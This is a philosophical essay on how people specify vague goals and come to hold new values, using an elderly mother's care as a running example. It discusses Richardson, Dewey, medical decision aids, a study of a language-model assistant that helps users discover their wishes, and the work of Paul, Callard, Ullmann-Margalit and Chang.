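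Suppose Mara wants a good old age for her mother, Irene, who is eighty-three, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. Mara assumes this means moving her somewhere safe. Irene says she would rather risk a fall in her own kitchen than live where other people decide when she eats. Mara's brother Paul has noticed that Irene is cheerful by day and low after dark, and asks whether the problem is the house or the evenings. The doctor says Irene's blood pressure tablets are probably making her dizzy, and that a lower dose would make falls less likely but a stroke slightly more likely. After some weeks of talking, Mara still wants a good old age for her mother, but she now takes that to mean Irene living in her own home, with company every evening, for as long as she can get around with one person's help.

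This meets Richardson's conditions. Both versions are ends, whereas "Paul must visit on Sundays" would be a duty, even if it follows from the plan. Any life that fits the longer description is a good old age, because the description keeps the original words and adds to them. "Living at home" alone would not meet this condition, since Irene could live at home and be miserable. The additions have content because they specify where, how and for how long. If Mara had only gone from wanting all her mother's days to be good to wanting some of them to be, she would have specified nothing. The additions are also relevant, unlike a requirement that the house number be even.

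The definition also separates a specification from a means. The lower dose is a means because it helps to bring about the life Irene wants, whereas living at home is a specification because it is part of that life. The definition distinguishes specification from revision as well. Eugene Garver's review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* gives an example of revision in which someone wants to be a doctor, but the more he learns about being one, the better law school looks. In Richardson's wider theory, people can reason about revisions too.

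Each person in the conversation added something different. Irene knows best which losses she could live with, and it is her life. Paul noticed something about her that she had not mentioned. The doctor supplied facts, as a helper could on Hume's view, but besides helping the family find a better means, those facts made them ask whether a good old age had to be a safe one.

Richardson's four conditions don't require any of this talk, however. Mara could have met all four by specifying the goal alone, as a good old age in a nursing home with a locked front door, if that could be a good life for someone. The reason to consult Irene has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from her authority over how she lives. Richardson later gave other people a larger part. He described a "deep compromise", in which people adjust their ends as well as their means to accommodate each other. He also came to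 think that two people can together settle what a vague right requires, though their solution becomes a new moral norm only if it gains wider social acceptance and the moral community as a whole ratifies it. Cruft (2023) discusses this account in *Moral powers and the moral community*.

### Ends-in-view

Irene's family have so far talked first and acted afterwards, but John Dewey thought that people learn what their ends should be largely by acting on them. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used the term "end-in-view" for a result that a person foresees and uses to guide what she is doing now. He wrote that people set up targets to make their shooting better, rather than shooting arrows because targets exist. In that respect, an end-in-view is like a plan or a hypothesis, and a person should expect to change it as she finds out what is possible and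 what it would require.

Dewey used a comic essay by Charles Lamb to show what happens when people ignore this. In the essay, a house burns down with pigs inside, and the people who find the pigs discover how good roast pork tastes. From then on, they burn down a house whenever they want some. They are right that pork is good to eat, but they make the mistake of judging it apart from what they do to get it. Dewey concluded that nobody can sensibly appraise an end without some idea of the means.

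Irene's family might try their plan for six weeks. The carer who comes on weekday evenings is kind, but Irene feels she has to entertain her and is relieved when the visit ends. She turns out to have missed the people she has known for years, and she does not mind an evening alone if a friend is coming the next day. So the family replace "company every evening" with "old friends or family several evenings a week". The new version is not a more specific form of the old one, because a week that satisfies it may include evenings alone. But both are more specific forms of the goal they began with, and the family could hardly have reached the better version just by talking.

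Dewey went further than Richardson in doubting that there are any ends in themselves. According to Garver, Dewey thought that believing in them encouraged fanaticism. One can learn from the six weeks without sharing Dewey's doubt about ends in themselves. But a person who follows his method and keeps adjusting her ends to what is possible may adjust them too far. If no friend ever came, for example, Irene might start to say that she had never much wanted company.

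### Is the choice of a specification arbitrary?

The most serious objection to the view is that people may pick one of the many possible specifications of a vague goal without reasoning their way to it. Irene could have a good old age at home with visitors, in Mara's spare room, or in a residential home by the sea, and all of these pass Richardson's test. If nothing favours one over another, Mara has only picked one, and a critic could say that her reasoning starts afterwards, when she looks for means.

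Richardson had already asked in his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. He answered that she should choose the specification that makes all her ends fit together best. Drawing on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, he held that a trained perception of the situation helps her notice which of her other ends are at stake. In the 1990 article he described this fit as mutual support among the norms a person accepts on reflection.

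The spare room fits badly with what Irene and Mara want, because Irene doesn't want to depend on her children and Mara's job takes her away for days at a time. The residential home is two hours from the choir Irene has sung in since she was forty. Irene's own house fits best, and if Paul asked Mara why they chose it, she could give him good reasons.

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that rational choice required a common measure. On that view, Mara would need one to judge fit, so that she could trade the choir against the risk of a fall. Richardson replied, in a passage that Garver quotes, that Sidgwick had confused how general a judgement is with how much authority it has, since some of people's firmest convictions are quite concrete. Irene may be surer that she won't have strangers telling her when to eat than she is of any general principle about old age. If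 so, the family should adjust the principle to fit her conviction.

Fit therefore constrains the choice but does not always determine it. If the choir had disbanded, the house and the seaside home might fit Irene's ends equally well. Richardson accepts that no ultimate principle fixes when argument should stop, and that the deliberator decides this herself. That seems right, and harmless if the remaining options are all good, since it is not irrational to pick one of two equally suitable flats.

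Two other gaps are more troubling. First, fit with a person's other ends is only as valuable as those ends. If Paul mainly wanted to protect his inheritance, the cheapest care would fit his ends very well. Richardson can reply that Paul would not accept that end on reflection, but some people would. Second, fit among "one's ends" is a standard for one person, but Irene, Mara and Paul each have their own ends. A plan could fit Mara's ends perfectly and Irene's hardly at all.

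The standard of fit answers the objection that people specify their goals for no reason. It does not guarantee that there is a single best specification, or that the best-fitting one is good. When several specifications fit about equally well, the person who suggests one first may in effect choose it, which matters a good deal for cooperation.

Garver finds Richardson's arguments convincing but raises a different worry. He points out that philosophers who denied that people can reason about ends sometimes had a practical purpose. He suggests that Mill and Sidgwick wanted to protect people from having to defend their ends in public. Once Irene's idea of a good old age is open to reasoning, her children can ask her to justify it, and she may not want to. The view needs some limit on who may take part in this reasoning and for what purpose.

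### Four kinds of doctor

Doctors have had to be explicit about this because they routinely help frightened people decide what they want. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel described four ideals of the doctor's role, which differ mainly in what they assume about the patient's values. They illustrated each with the same patient, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread to the lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. Given the evidence at the time, radiation after removal of the lump was clearly worthwhile for her, but the benefit of chemotherapy was uncertain.

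| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's task | Advice to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Promote her well-being, whatever she currently prefers | Radiation and chemotherapy |
| Informative | Defined, fixed and known to her | Supply the facts and carry out her choice | None, only the options and their risks |
| Interpretive | Inchoate and conflicting | Help her work out what her values are | Radiation without chemotherapy |
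| Deliberative | Open to development and revision | Persuade her of the most admirable values | Radiation, and a clinical trial of chemotherapy |

The informative doctor is the medical version of a helper who takes people's goals as given. Emanuel and Emanuel object that patients are often unsure what they want, and that people can reflect on their desires and change them. They find the same assumption in some accounts of "shared decision making", where the doctor brings the facts and the patient the values, and neither helps the other with their part.

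The interpretive doctor is the one who helps the patient specify her goal. He listens, then suggests that she wants to fight the cancer in a way that leaves her with a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital. His suggestion fits Richardson's definition because it keeps her goal of fighting the cancer and adds how she wants to do it. It also fits her other goals, since months of chemotherapy would interfere with rebuilding her life. The doctor then asks whether he has understood her and offers to talk again in a few days.

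Emanuel and Emanuel give another case where they think this approach is probably justified. A 65-year-old woman with leukaemia has decided to refuse more chemotherapy if she relapses. She relapses a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and is torn. The doctor has no new medical fact that would settle the matter, and her earlier decision did not take the grandchild into account. She needs to work out what she was refusing, and whether she would still refuse chemotherapy if it might let her see the baby.

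The weakness of the interpretive model is that the doctor may misread the patient's values or mistake his own for hers. Emanuel and Emanuel warn that doctors with little time and little interpretive skill may unwittingly impose their own values. A patient who is ill and unsure of her views may accept the doctor's account of them too easily. A doctor who disliked chemotherapy could have made the same speech to the legal aide, and she might have agreed that it described her values.

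Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that autonomy includes assessing one's own values critically, and that a doctor who only interprets has to keep quiet about whether a patient's values are worth having. Their deliberative doctor recommends the trial partly because it would help women who get the disease later. That may be good advice, but he is inviting her to take on another goal, not just making her existing one more precise.

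### Decision aids and matching choices

Patient decision aids, such as leaflets, videos and websites, offer some of this help without depending on one doctor's skill. They explain the benefits and harms of each option and help people clarify what matters to them. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, most recently reviewed these aids in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). The review covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, such as heart treatment and joint replacement.

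Compared with usual care, the aids raised people's scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the proportion who had an accurate idea of the risks. People also felt less uncertain about their own values, and fewer left the decision to the clinician. They did not regret their decisions any less. Consultations in which clinicians used an aid took about a minute and a half longer.

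In 21 trials with 9,377 participants, people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as those who did not to choose the option that matched their informed values. This is the result that bears most directly on specification. The counts in *Evidence Profile Q1*, by the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario, work out to about 45 per cent of people with an aid and 28 per cent without one. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. Results varied between trials far more than chance would explain (I², a standard index of inconsistency, was 92 per cent). The previous edition of the review (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) found a larger effect, but from only ten trials and with low-quality evidence.

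It is less clear what a match means. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, which describes a decision aid for patients, says that researchers have no standard criteria for it, and Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, still find confusion about how to define and measure informed choice. Reder and Kolip (2017) take a common approach in their breast screening trial, *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, treating informed choice as made up of knowledge, attitude, and intention or uptake. By such measures, a woman chooses well if she understands the facts and either likes the idea of screening and goes, or dislikes it and stays away.

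Such a measure requires a woman's values to stay the same only long enough for researchers to compare them with her choice, so it does not strictly assume that values are fixed in advance. She might have formed her attitude ten minutes earlier, while using the aid. A match therefore cannot show where her values came from, and an aid that nudged her towards both an attitude and the option that goes with it would score as well as one that helped her think. If researchers instead recorded her values before she used the aid, they would count it as a failure when she thought hard and changed her mind. The measure captures a small part of Richardson's standard, namely whether one choice fits a few stated values at one time.

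Two studies give good reason to doubt that patients arrive with their values settled. *Clarifying values*, an earlier review of methods for helping patients work out their values, describes a study of men with early prostate cancer who had already talked to two specialists. Within hours of using a decision aid, almost all of them had changed which treatment features they said affected their decision. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 patients in family practices about decisions like Irene's. Living as long as possible and suffering as little as possible both got a median rating of 10 out of 10, and some of the ratings were hardly related to the treatments people said they would want. One explanation is that people cannot connect their values to treatments. Another is that their values are still too vague to conflict, and that someone who rates both goals at 10 has yet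 to work out what she would give up for either.

Structured exercises seem to help a little. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomized trials of 43 active methods, such as ranking what matters or allocating points. These methods reduced choices that went against people's values by about 4 in every 100. In the most effective ones, people rate the importance of each consideration and a program calculates which option fits their ratings. The calculation may clarify their thinking, or they may simply choose the option the program shows as the best fit, which would produce a match even if the ratings were poor. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested a method that works out people's priorities from a series of ratings. Participants made choices that matched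 their values better, but they felt no clearer about those values.

### An assistant that offers possibilities

Rating scales work only if someone already knows which considerations to list. When people write or design something, they often can't say what they want until they see it. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model for a personal essay, dislikes the result and asks for "a unique tone". The model asks what kind of tone, but she doesn't know. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, she realizes that she wants a narrator who reveals a lot but stays composed.

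To train a model to help such users, Kim and colleagues built a simulated one. Her wishes form a tree that runs from general to specific, say from an animal to a pet to a cat. At the start she is aware only of the most general ones. If I_t is the set of wishes she has discovered by turn t, and r_t is the assistant's reply, then

I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {I′ ∈ R(I_t) : φ(r_t, I′) = 1}

Here R(I_t) contains the wishes she could discover next, each one step below a wish she has already discovered. The function φ equals 1 if the reply asks about such a wish directly or includes something that satisfies it. Suppose she has asked for a poem with an animal in it. A poem about a dog shows her that she wants a pet, because a dog is a pet. She could then discover "cat", which is one step below "pet". An option that doesn't quite satisfy a wish can also help, since related options add up until she begins to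 recognize the wish, and then fully recognizes it.

The simulated user can ask only for what she has discovered. An open question such as "what type of pet?" fails because the answer is "cat" and she doesn't know that yet. A reply with three sample verses, about a rabbit, a parrot and a cat, would succeed. During training, the assistant earns one point for each wish the user discovers, minus a penalty for long replies.

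Kim and colleagues trained two small language models in this way and tested them in five-turn conversations with simulated users. The scores below show the percentage of wishes that users discovered, excluding wishes they discovered with every model or with none. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the untrained model, the same model instructed to help users discover what they want, and, for Llama, a version trained mainly to ask clarifying questions.

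| Task | Llama, best alternative | Llama, DiscoverLLM | Qwen, best alternative | Qwen, DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The gains are moderate, and absent for Llama in technical writing. Even the best versions satisfied fewer than 40 per cent of users' most specific wishes. When Kim and colleagues instructed Llama to support discovery, it mostly asked clarifying questions, and its scores fell in all three tasks. Qwen responded to the same instruction by offering concrete options, and its scores rose or held steady. But Kim and colleagues designed the simulated user so that it couldn't answer most open questions, so the comparison can't show whether real people find such questions useless.

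The study with 75 human participants gives better, though limited, evidence about that. Each participant wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84 per cent rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the untrained model and 72 per cent for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, only one more person gave such a rating to DiscoverLLM than to the untrained model. Participants who used DiscoverLLM tended to become highly satisfied earlier and to spend less time. Some felt that it had anticipated their thoughts, and others found the options overwhelming or rather standardized.

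The simulated user never changes her mind, because wishes are only added to the set. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption against their 75 human conversations and found a real reversal in only four. This supports the assumption for writing tasks that took about fifteen minutes on average, but Irene's family needed six weeks to find out that they had been wrong about the evenings. People doing longer work with language models also seem to want to go back and try something else. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight heavy users, and seven had trouble exploring an alternative without losing their context or cluttering the conversation. The researchers built an interface that lets conversations branch, and 24 people used it for five days. Participants still did most of their work in the ordinary chat, and used the map of branches to compare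 and return to earlier ideas.

### Discovering a wish or making one

Kim and colleagues say their system helps users "form and discover" what they want, but they acknowledge that they model only the discovery of wishes, not their construction. Their assistant can bring out only what the user was already disposed to want. They add that real users may start with no direction and construct their wishes entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over the result.

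The admission is important, although the paper lists it among its assumptions. Kim and colleagues made each tree by taking a finished piece of work, such as a story, having a language model list everything specific about it, and then making the list steadily more general. The simulated user starts at the general end, but her specific wishes exist before the first message, and nothing the assistant offers can add to them. Formally, she is closer to the human in an assistance game than to Mara before the soil test, because her goal is fixed and only how much of it she can recognize and express changes.

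This also removes the hardest part of specification, which is deciding which of two conflicting wishes should give way. Irene's family spent most of their time on such decisions. Each step down the tree meets Richardson's condition about satisfaction, since a poem with a cat in it is a poem with an animal in it. But the branches are independent, and all the wishes come from one finished story, so at least one story satisfies them all and the simulated user never finds that two of her wishes conflict.

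When the assistant works with real people, it is hard to tell whether they discover their goals or construct them. In one simulated conversation, the assistant offers three versions of a story about a fugitive, and the user realizes that she wants a cyberpunk setting. Her tree guarantees that she was already disposed to want it. A human user who said the same might also have been disposed to want it, or she might have liked it best of the three but been just as happy with a Western if offered one. Either could be true of the participant who wrote that the model "knew my needs".

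An experiment could help to show whether an assistant discovers people's wishes or helps to make them. Researchers could give people the same vague task, show them different options at random, and compare what they end up wanting. If people wanted similar things whatever they saw, that would suggest the assistant had discovered their wishes. If their wishes followed the options and they were equally satisfied, the assistant would have helped to make those wishes. That need not be a fault, because Paul's question about the evenings also influenced what his family came to want, and the result suited Irene. But Paul knew his mother, and she could tell him he was wrong. An assistant trained to earn a reward for each wish it brings out has no comparable reason to check whether the wish fits the rest of the user's life.

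Specifying an end also requires having a vague one first. Someone who asks for a poem with an animal in it has given her helper a vague end to work from, but Tom's love of the garden did not start from one. For cases like his, Agnes Callard introduced the idea of a proleptic reason, which is a reason to pursue a value that one so far grasps only in part.

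## The view that people can acquire values they do not yet hold

Some philosophers think people can acquire a new value, as Tom did with the garden, for good reasons and partly through their own efforts. It is hard to see what those reasons could be, since Tom's reasons in March came from what he cared about then, and he did not yet care about gardens.

L. A. Paul drew wide attention to a closely related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argued that the usual way of making a large decision fails when the decision will change the person who makes it.

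### Deciding whether to have a child

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without having the experience, and changes what she most cares about. Paul's invented example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they say only a vampire can understand why, and becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

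Her main real example is having a first child. The argument in Paul (2015), *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, and takes the option with the highest expected value.
2. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them.
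3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
4. So a childless person cannot estimate, even roughly, how good that outcome would be for her.
5. So she cannot rationally decide on this basis, whether she decides to have a child or to remain childless.

For the third step, Paul relies on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She may know all the physics of colour, but she doesn't know what red looks like until she leaves. She also can't tell beforehand whether seeing it will delight or frighten her.

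A would-be parent who doesn't know how much she would value having a child is like someone offered a bet with an unknown prize. Someone who stakes 100 dollars at even odds to win 105 has an expected gain of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or 2.50. If the prize is an unknown amount x, her expected gain is 0.5x − 50, which she can't use to decide until she can put some limits on x. Rules for choosing without knowing the odds don't help either. A cautious diner can order the dish whose worst version is least bad only if she has some idea how bad each one could be, and Paul points out that someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, doesn't know how bad it could be.

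The change in what a person cares about adds another difficulty. Having a child may alter a parent's preferences so that a life she would have rated as bad beforehand turns out to be good by her new standards. Even a perfect forecast of that life would leave her wondering which standards to use. (Richard Pettigrew proposes that she give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves.)

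Many philosophers reject the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have been through the change, so having a child would not be transformative for her. This reply protects Paul's argument but means that it applies to fewer people.

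Other critics grant the third step but dispute the fourth. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a case in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but can't say what it was like. It seems rational to look, so a person can know that an experience would be good without knowing what it would be like. Paul replies that anyone who looks for this reason is relying on other people's verdicts rather than on what the experience would be like for her. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides not to have one because of statistics about parents' well-being. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre.

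The reply concedes that other people's reports can make a choice rational, though not in the way most people want to make it. The reports also have to agree, as they do about the box. Paul reviewed the research on parents and found mixed results, though many measures suggested that those with children at home were less satisfied with life on average. How many parents feel transformed at all is also an empirical question. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey people before and after a birth to find out whether they think they learned something profound that only the experience could have taught them.

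Paul's own solution is for a person to ask whether she wants to discover who she would become as a parent, rather than whether she would enjoy being one. Paul calls this discovery revelation. The person can know before she chooses whether she wants it, so she can choose rationally and still make the choice her own.

Agnes Callard objects that any transformative experience would provide a discovery. Tom would have discovered a new self through the garden, but also through a motorbike workshop or a spell in the army, so wanting to find out who he will become gives him no reason to prefer one to another. *Choosing to be changed* adds that choosing for the sake of revelation leaves out moral reasons and the person's existing sense of who she is. For example, a couple who had a child purely to find out how parenthood would change them would not be considering the child.

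### Aspiration

Callard also questions whether people acquire new values in a single leap into the unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that people often spend a long time thinking and learning about parenthood before they try for a child, so the decision comes in the middle of a longer change. She calls such a change aspiration when people bring it about themselves, by working towards a value they do not yet fully grasp.

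Acquiring a value takes work because valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, follows Samuel Scheffler in dividing valuing into four parts. A person who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards all these responses as warranted. Callard says she has only the belief, and that her friends would be mystified if she went to Germany for an opera. She could not acquire the other three just by deciding to, because judging that one ought to feel something doesn't usually produce the feeling.

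Callard distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. Her example of self-cultivation comes from visiting relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian, when she kept having to refuse the food they had cooked. She valued being a good guest, so she started eating meat and tried to enjoy it. She could see beforehand exactly what she would gain. Her example of aspiration is the few years she spent studying classics. When she applied to graduate school, she could have said only that she wanted something like a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin. The value of this work became clearer to her as she did it, and she came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts.

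Stigler and Becker's music listener, whose tastes never change, would count as a self-cultivator because she invests in skill to get more of something she already wants. Callard would say that this account leaves out people who don't yet know what there is to want.

### The music student's reasons

Callard's best-known example of a proleptic reason is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that she must already care about it a little, or she wouldn't have signed up. But she doesn't love it yet. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes such a student as wanting her teacher's approval and arranging to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't slip off to a film instead. Once there, she pinches herself to stay awake. She may promise herself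 a chocolate bar if she gets to the end of an opera.

The student doesn't yet value the music enough to stay for it alone, since she wouldn't need the chocolate if she did. The chocolate doesn't fully explain why she stays either, because she could buy a bar and go home. Callard argues that her reason has two sides. The near side appeals to the person she is now, and includes the chocolate and the teacher's praise. The far side is the value of the music itself, which she will see fully only if she succeeds. The chocolate and praise keep her in her seat, and she wants them to because of the value of the music.

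This is why her reason is proleptic, or anticipatory. She could state it only roughly and would admit that her statement fell short. If the teacher asked why she was taking the class, she could truthfully say "to learn to love music," but she doesn't yet know what loving it involves.

The music student's ignorance differs from that of someone who only has to specify a vague goal. In an example Callard borrows from Bernard Williams, a man wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided what kind. He can still finish his work in the afternoon and know exactly why, because any entertaining evening would be better with his work done. He could also settle the details before doing anything. The student has to act first, because she finds out what she is after by listening, and her uncertainty affects everything she does for the class. Callard remarks that if she buys a bus pass to get there, she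 doesn't fully know why she is buying it.

### The dilemma of self-creation

Callard adapts an argument by Galen Strawson into a dilemma that seems to make aspiration impossible. If a person's new value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what they implied, and the value is not really new. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside, and the change was not her own doing.

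Someone who takes up running for her health, and comes to value it as a means to health, has not acquired a new end. It makes little difference if she used to hate running, because we can still ask why she didn't give up on health instead. Either she cared about health more, which is a value she already had, or she had no reason and was merely lucky. If her concern for health was once new, the same dilemma applies to it, and tracing her values back far enough leads to an infant, who could not have created any.

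Callard restates the dilemma as two requirements. The continuity requirement is that the earlier and later selves are linked by normative dependence, meaning that one takes its standards from the other. The novelty requirement is that the later self has at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These conflict only if the later self must take its standards from the earlier one, and Callard proposes that the earlier self takes its standards from the later one instead. A music student, for example, judges her efforts by how close they bring her to being the music lover she hopes to become. Her love of music is new because she can't derive it from what she valued before, but she didn't acquire it by accident, because she was trying to reach it.

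The student's present half-understanding causes what she does now, and her efforts cause her later understanding, so this view does not require the future to cause the past. Her later understanding bears on her earlier efforts only as the standard for assessing them. Pinching oneself at a concert is normally a sign of boredom, but the student's pinching counts as a response to the value of music only because she does it in order to listen one day without pinching.

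Callard is right that a partial grasp of something can guide a person towards a better one. A sceptic could say that the dilemma returns at each step, since when the student notices something new in a string quartet, either her existing inkling led her to it or it simply struck her. But this argument would also rule out ordinary learning. A pupil who half understands a proof works towards standards of rigour that she doesn't yet have, and when she sees why the proof works, nobody concludes that she either knew all along or got there by luck.

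The pupil is learning because there is something about the proof to get right. Callard's answer depends on there also being something in the music for the student to appreciate. Otherwise the student is only changing, not learning. It is easy to accept that a string quartet has something to appreciate, but harder to accept this of a fashion or a cause. Callard says in the 2017 essay that she is assuming the changes she discusses are for the better. A person whose friends are drawing her into a conspiracy theory may also work hard at an idea she half understands, and look up to the believer she hopes to become. Callard's account shows how a change can be a person's own work, but it does not by itself show that the change is an improvement.

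People who stop halfway are another difficulty. Callard calls her own career as a classicist "brief and doomed", so she never became the accomplished classicist whose standards were supposed to govern her early efforts. Yet some of her Greek compositions must have been better than others at the time. The natural explanation is that other people already had the appreciation she was working towards and could judge her work by it.

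### Teachers, parents and fellow learners

Other people have a larger part in aspiration than in self-cultivation. Callard's example of self-cultivation, taken from Jean Hampton, is an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and finally left Wall Street for clown school. Friends may have encouraged him, but they aren't essential to the story because he already knew what he wanted. An aspirant needs others to help her grasp what she wants, and she needs those people to love the thing she is still trying to love.

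A patient who only wants to be cured can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor, because she knows what she wants and doesn't have to learn how to provide it. But a music student has to learn to appreciate the music herself, because that appreciation is what she is trying to acquire. For the same reason, a helper who did all of Tom's weeding would spare him effort but might also keep him from ever caring about the garden.

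Callard says that aspirants can't tell with confidence whether they are doing well, so they rely on teachers and others to assess them. A music teacher can say which recording to try next, and that boredom in the slow movement is normal and will pass. Fellow learners lack this authority, but they offer company and some competition, and a friend who started six months earlier shows that the change is possible. Parents have the most influence, because they shape a child's values before the child can take part. Callard argues that the passions people develop after leaving home, such as for food, politics or philosophy, often can't be traced to a parent's influence or an earlier commitment, but she doesn't claim that people create their early values for themselves.

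Callard argues that the change is the learner's own work rather than the teacher's, even if the teacher chose the music, praised the right responses and corrected the wrong ones. In her view, teachers assist the learner's activity and do not replace it. She compares the learner to a child on a bicycle, who relies less and less on a helper's support as she learns to balance. Following Joseph Raz, Callard counts a change as a person's own if they make it in response to what they take to be reasons for it. By this standard, learning to love music with help can be the learner's own work, just as learning to swim with help can.

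Suppose a retired gardener on the street takes an interest in Tom. In April, Tom thins the seedlings because she tells him to, though it seems a waste to him. By June he thins them unprompted, and in September he prunes a currant bush in a way she advised against and can explain why. His disagreement is good evidence that he has come to value gardening for himself, because he now notices things in the garden that she did not teach him to see. If he still checked her face for approval after every cut, it would be more likely that he had only acquired a wish to please her.

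A learner's growing independence is weaker evidence than it looks that the change is his own. A recruit to a sect may also need less and less prompting, and may end up correcting newer members. The test seems to be whether the learner's own experience could have led him to stop. The retired gardener can let Tom find out that he hates gardening, and a good music teacher can accept that a student has listened carefully and remains unmoved. But if a teacher treats every doubt as a sign that the learner has further to go, the learner's judgement can never count against the teacher. Aspirants are especially vulnerable to this because they expect to be bored and to misunderstand at first. Depending on a teacher is compatible with the change being the learner's own, but it gives the teacher a good deal of power over someone who can't yet judge whether the teacher is using it well.

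### Converting and drifting

Many people acquire new values without working for them. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essays *Opting* (mid-1980s) and *Big Decisions* (2006) distinguish three ways in which people's lives change direction. In opting, a person knowingly makes a large, irrevocable choice that will change what she believes and wants. In converting, the change takes hold of a person who no longer sees any real alternative to it, as in a sudden religious conversion. In drifting, a person takes one small step after another and only afterwards sees how much her life has changed.

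Aspiration falls between opting and drifting. It usually takes as long as drifting, but the aspirant is trying to acquire a new value. By this test, much of Tom's year was probably drift. He turned up on Saturdays because he had promised the neighbour a garden, and he wasn't trying to become someone who loved gardens. He may have begun to aspire in the summer, when he started reading about soil and asked to learn pruning. Drifting of this kind is probably common. Carel and Kidd (2020), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences build up gradually over long periods, and that people are open to them partly because they are vulnerable and depend on others. Callard's account applies only to people who have at least an inkling of what they are working towards, so it covers fewer changes of value than her examples might suggest.

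Ullmann-Margalit thought that decision theory holds only for middle-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics holds only for middle-sized objects. For big decisions, she suggested that people aim to be reasonable when they can't be strictly rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means making a smaller break with one's present life and keeping a way back, for instance by living with someone before marrying them. Tom could have tried a single vegetable bed before giving up the whole plot. The advice helps would-be parents less, because nobody can have a child on a trial basis. Small steps are also risky, because someone who looks only one step ahead may end up in a life she would have refused if she had seen the whole of it.

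### Creating a reason by commitment

Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued in 1977 that people often just pick between options because nothing favours either one, as with two identical cans of soup. They thought some of life's largest choices might be like this. Ruth Chang thinks people can do more than pick. In *Transformative Choices* (2015), she considers cases in which "the making of the choice itself transforms you", and sets aside those in which the change comes from a later experience, such as having a child.

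Her account relies on the idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Suppose that Tom, who now loves the garden, also plays in a brass band and has time to commit properly to only one of them. He knows both well and can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would settle the matter. But when the band buys slightly better music stands, he is no closer to a decision. His difficulty need not come from ignorance, since he might have all the relevant facts and still find the two on a par.

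Chang holds that when a person's other reasons leave a choice open, he can create a further reason by committing himself to one option. If Tom commits himself to the garden, his commitment adds to the reasons he already had for it, and the garden becomes what he has most reason to choose. He also makes himself a person for whom that is the rational choice. But he can't create a reason to sell the neighbour's bench in this way if his other reasons already count against selling it.

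A reason that someone creates by an act of will may be too easy to take back. If Tom's commitment is all that favours the garden, he can commit himself to the band on Monday and then have most reason to choose the band instead. Chang can reply that someone who switches whenever it suits him never committed himself. That is plausible, but it means that commitment requires some steadiness over time, which a single decision doesn't guarantee.

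Callard's discussion of Sartre suggests a different objection to Chang. In Sartre's story, a young man must choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. Callard argues that he cares deeply about both before he decides, so his decision develops a value he already has rather than giving him a new one. The same is true of Tom, who already loved the garden and the band. If Tom had cared about neither, his commitment would have been arbitrary, and the dilemma of self-creation would apply to it. This makes it hard to use Chang's account to explain in general how people come to value things. It works better for someone who already sees the value of several lives and has to choose which one to lead.

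For that reason, the two philosophers disagree mainly about cases such as parenthood, which people could describe in either way. A couple may say that they didn't know what they were getting into and had to learn to love family life, or that they knew well enough and decided to become a family. A friend would also help differently in each case. She could show an aspirant more of what there is to value, whereas someone with two good options on a par may only need her to take his commitment seriously once he has made it.

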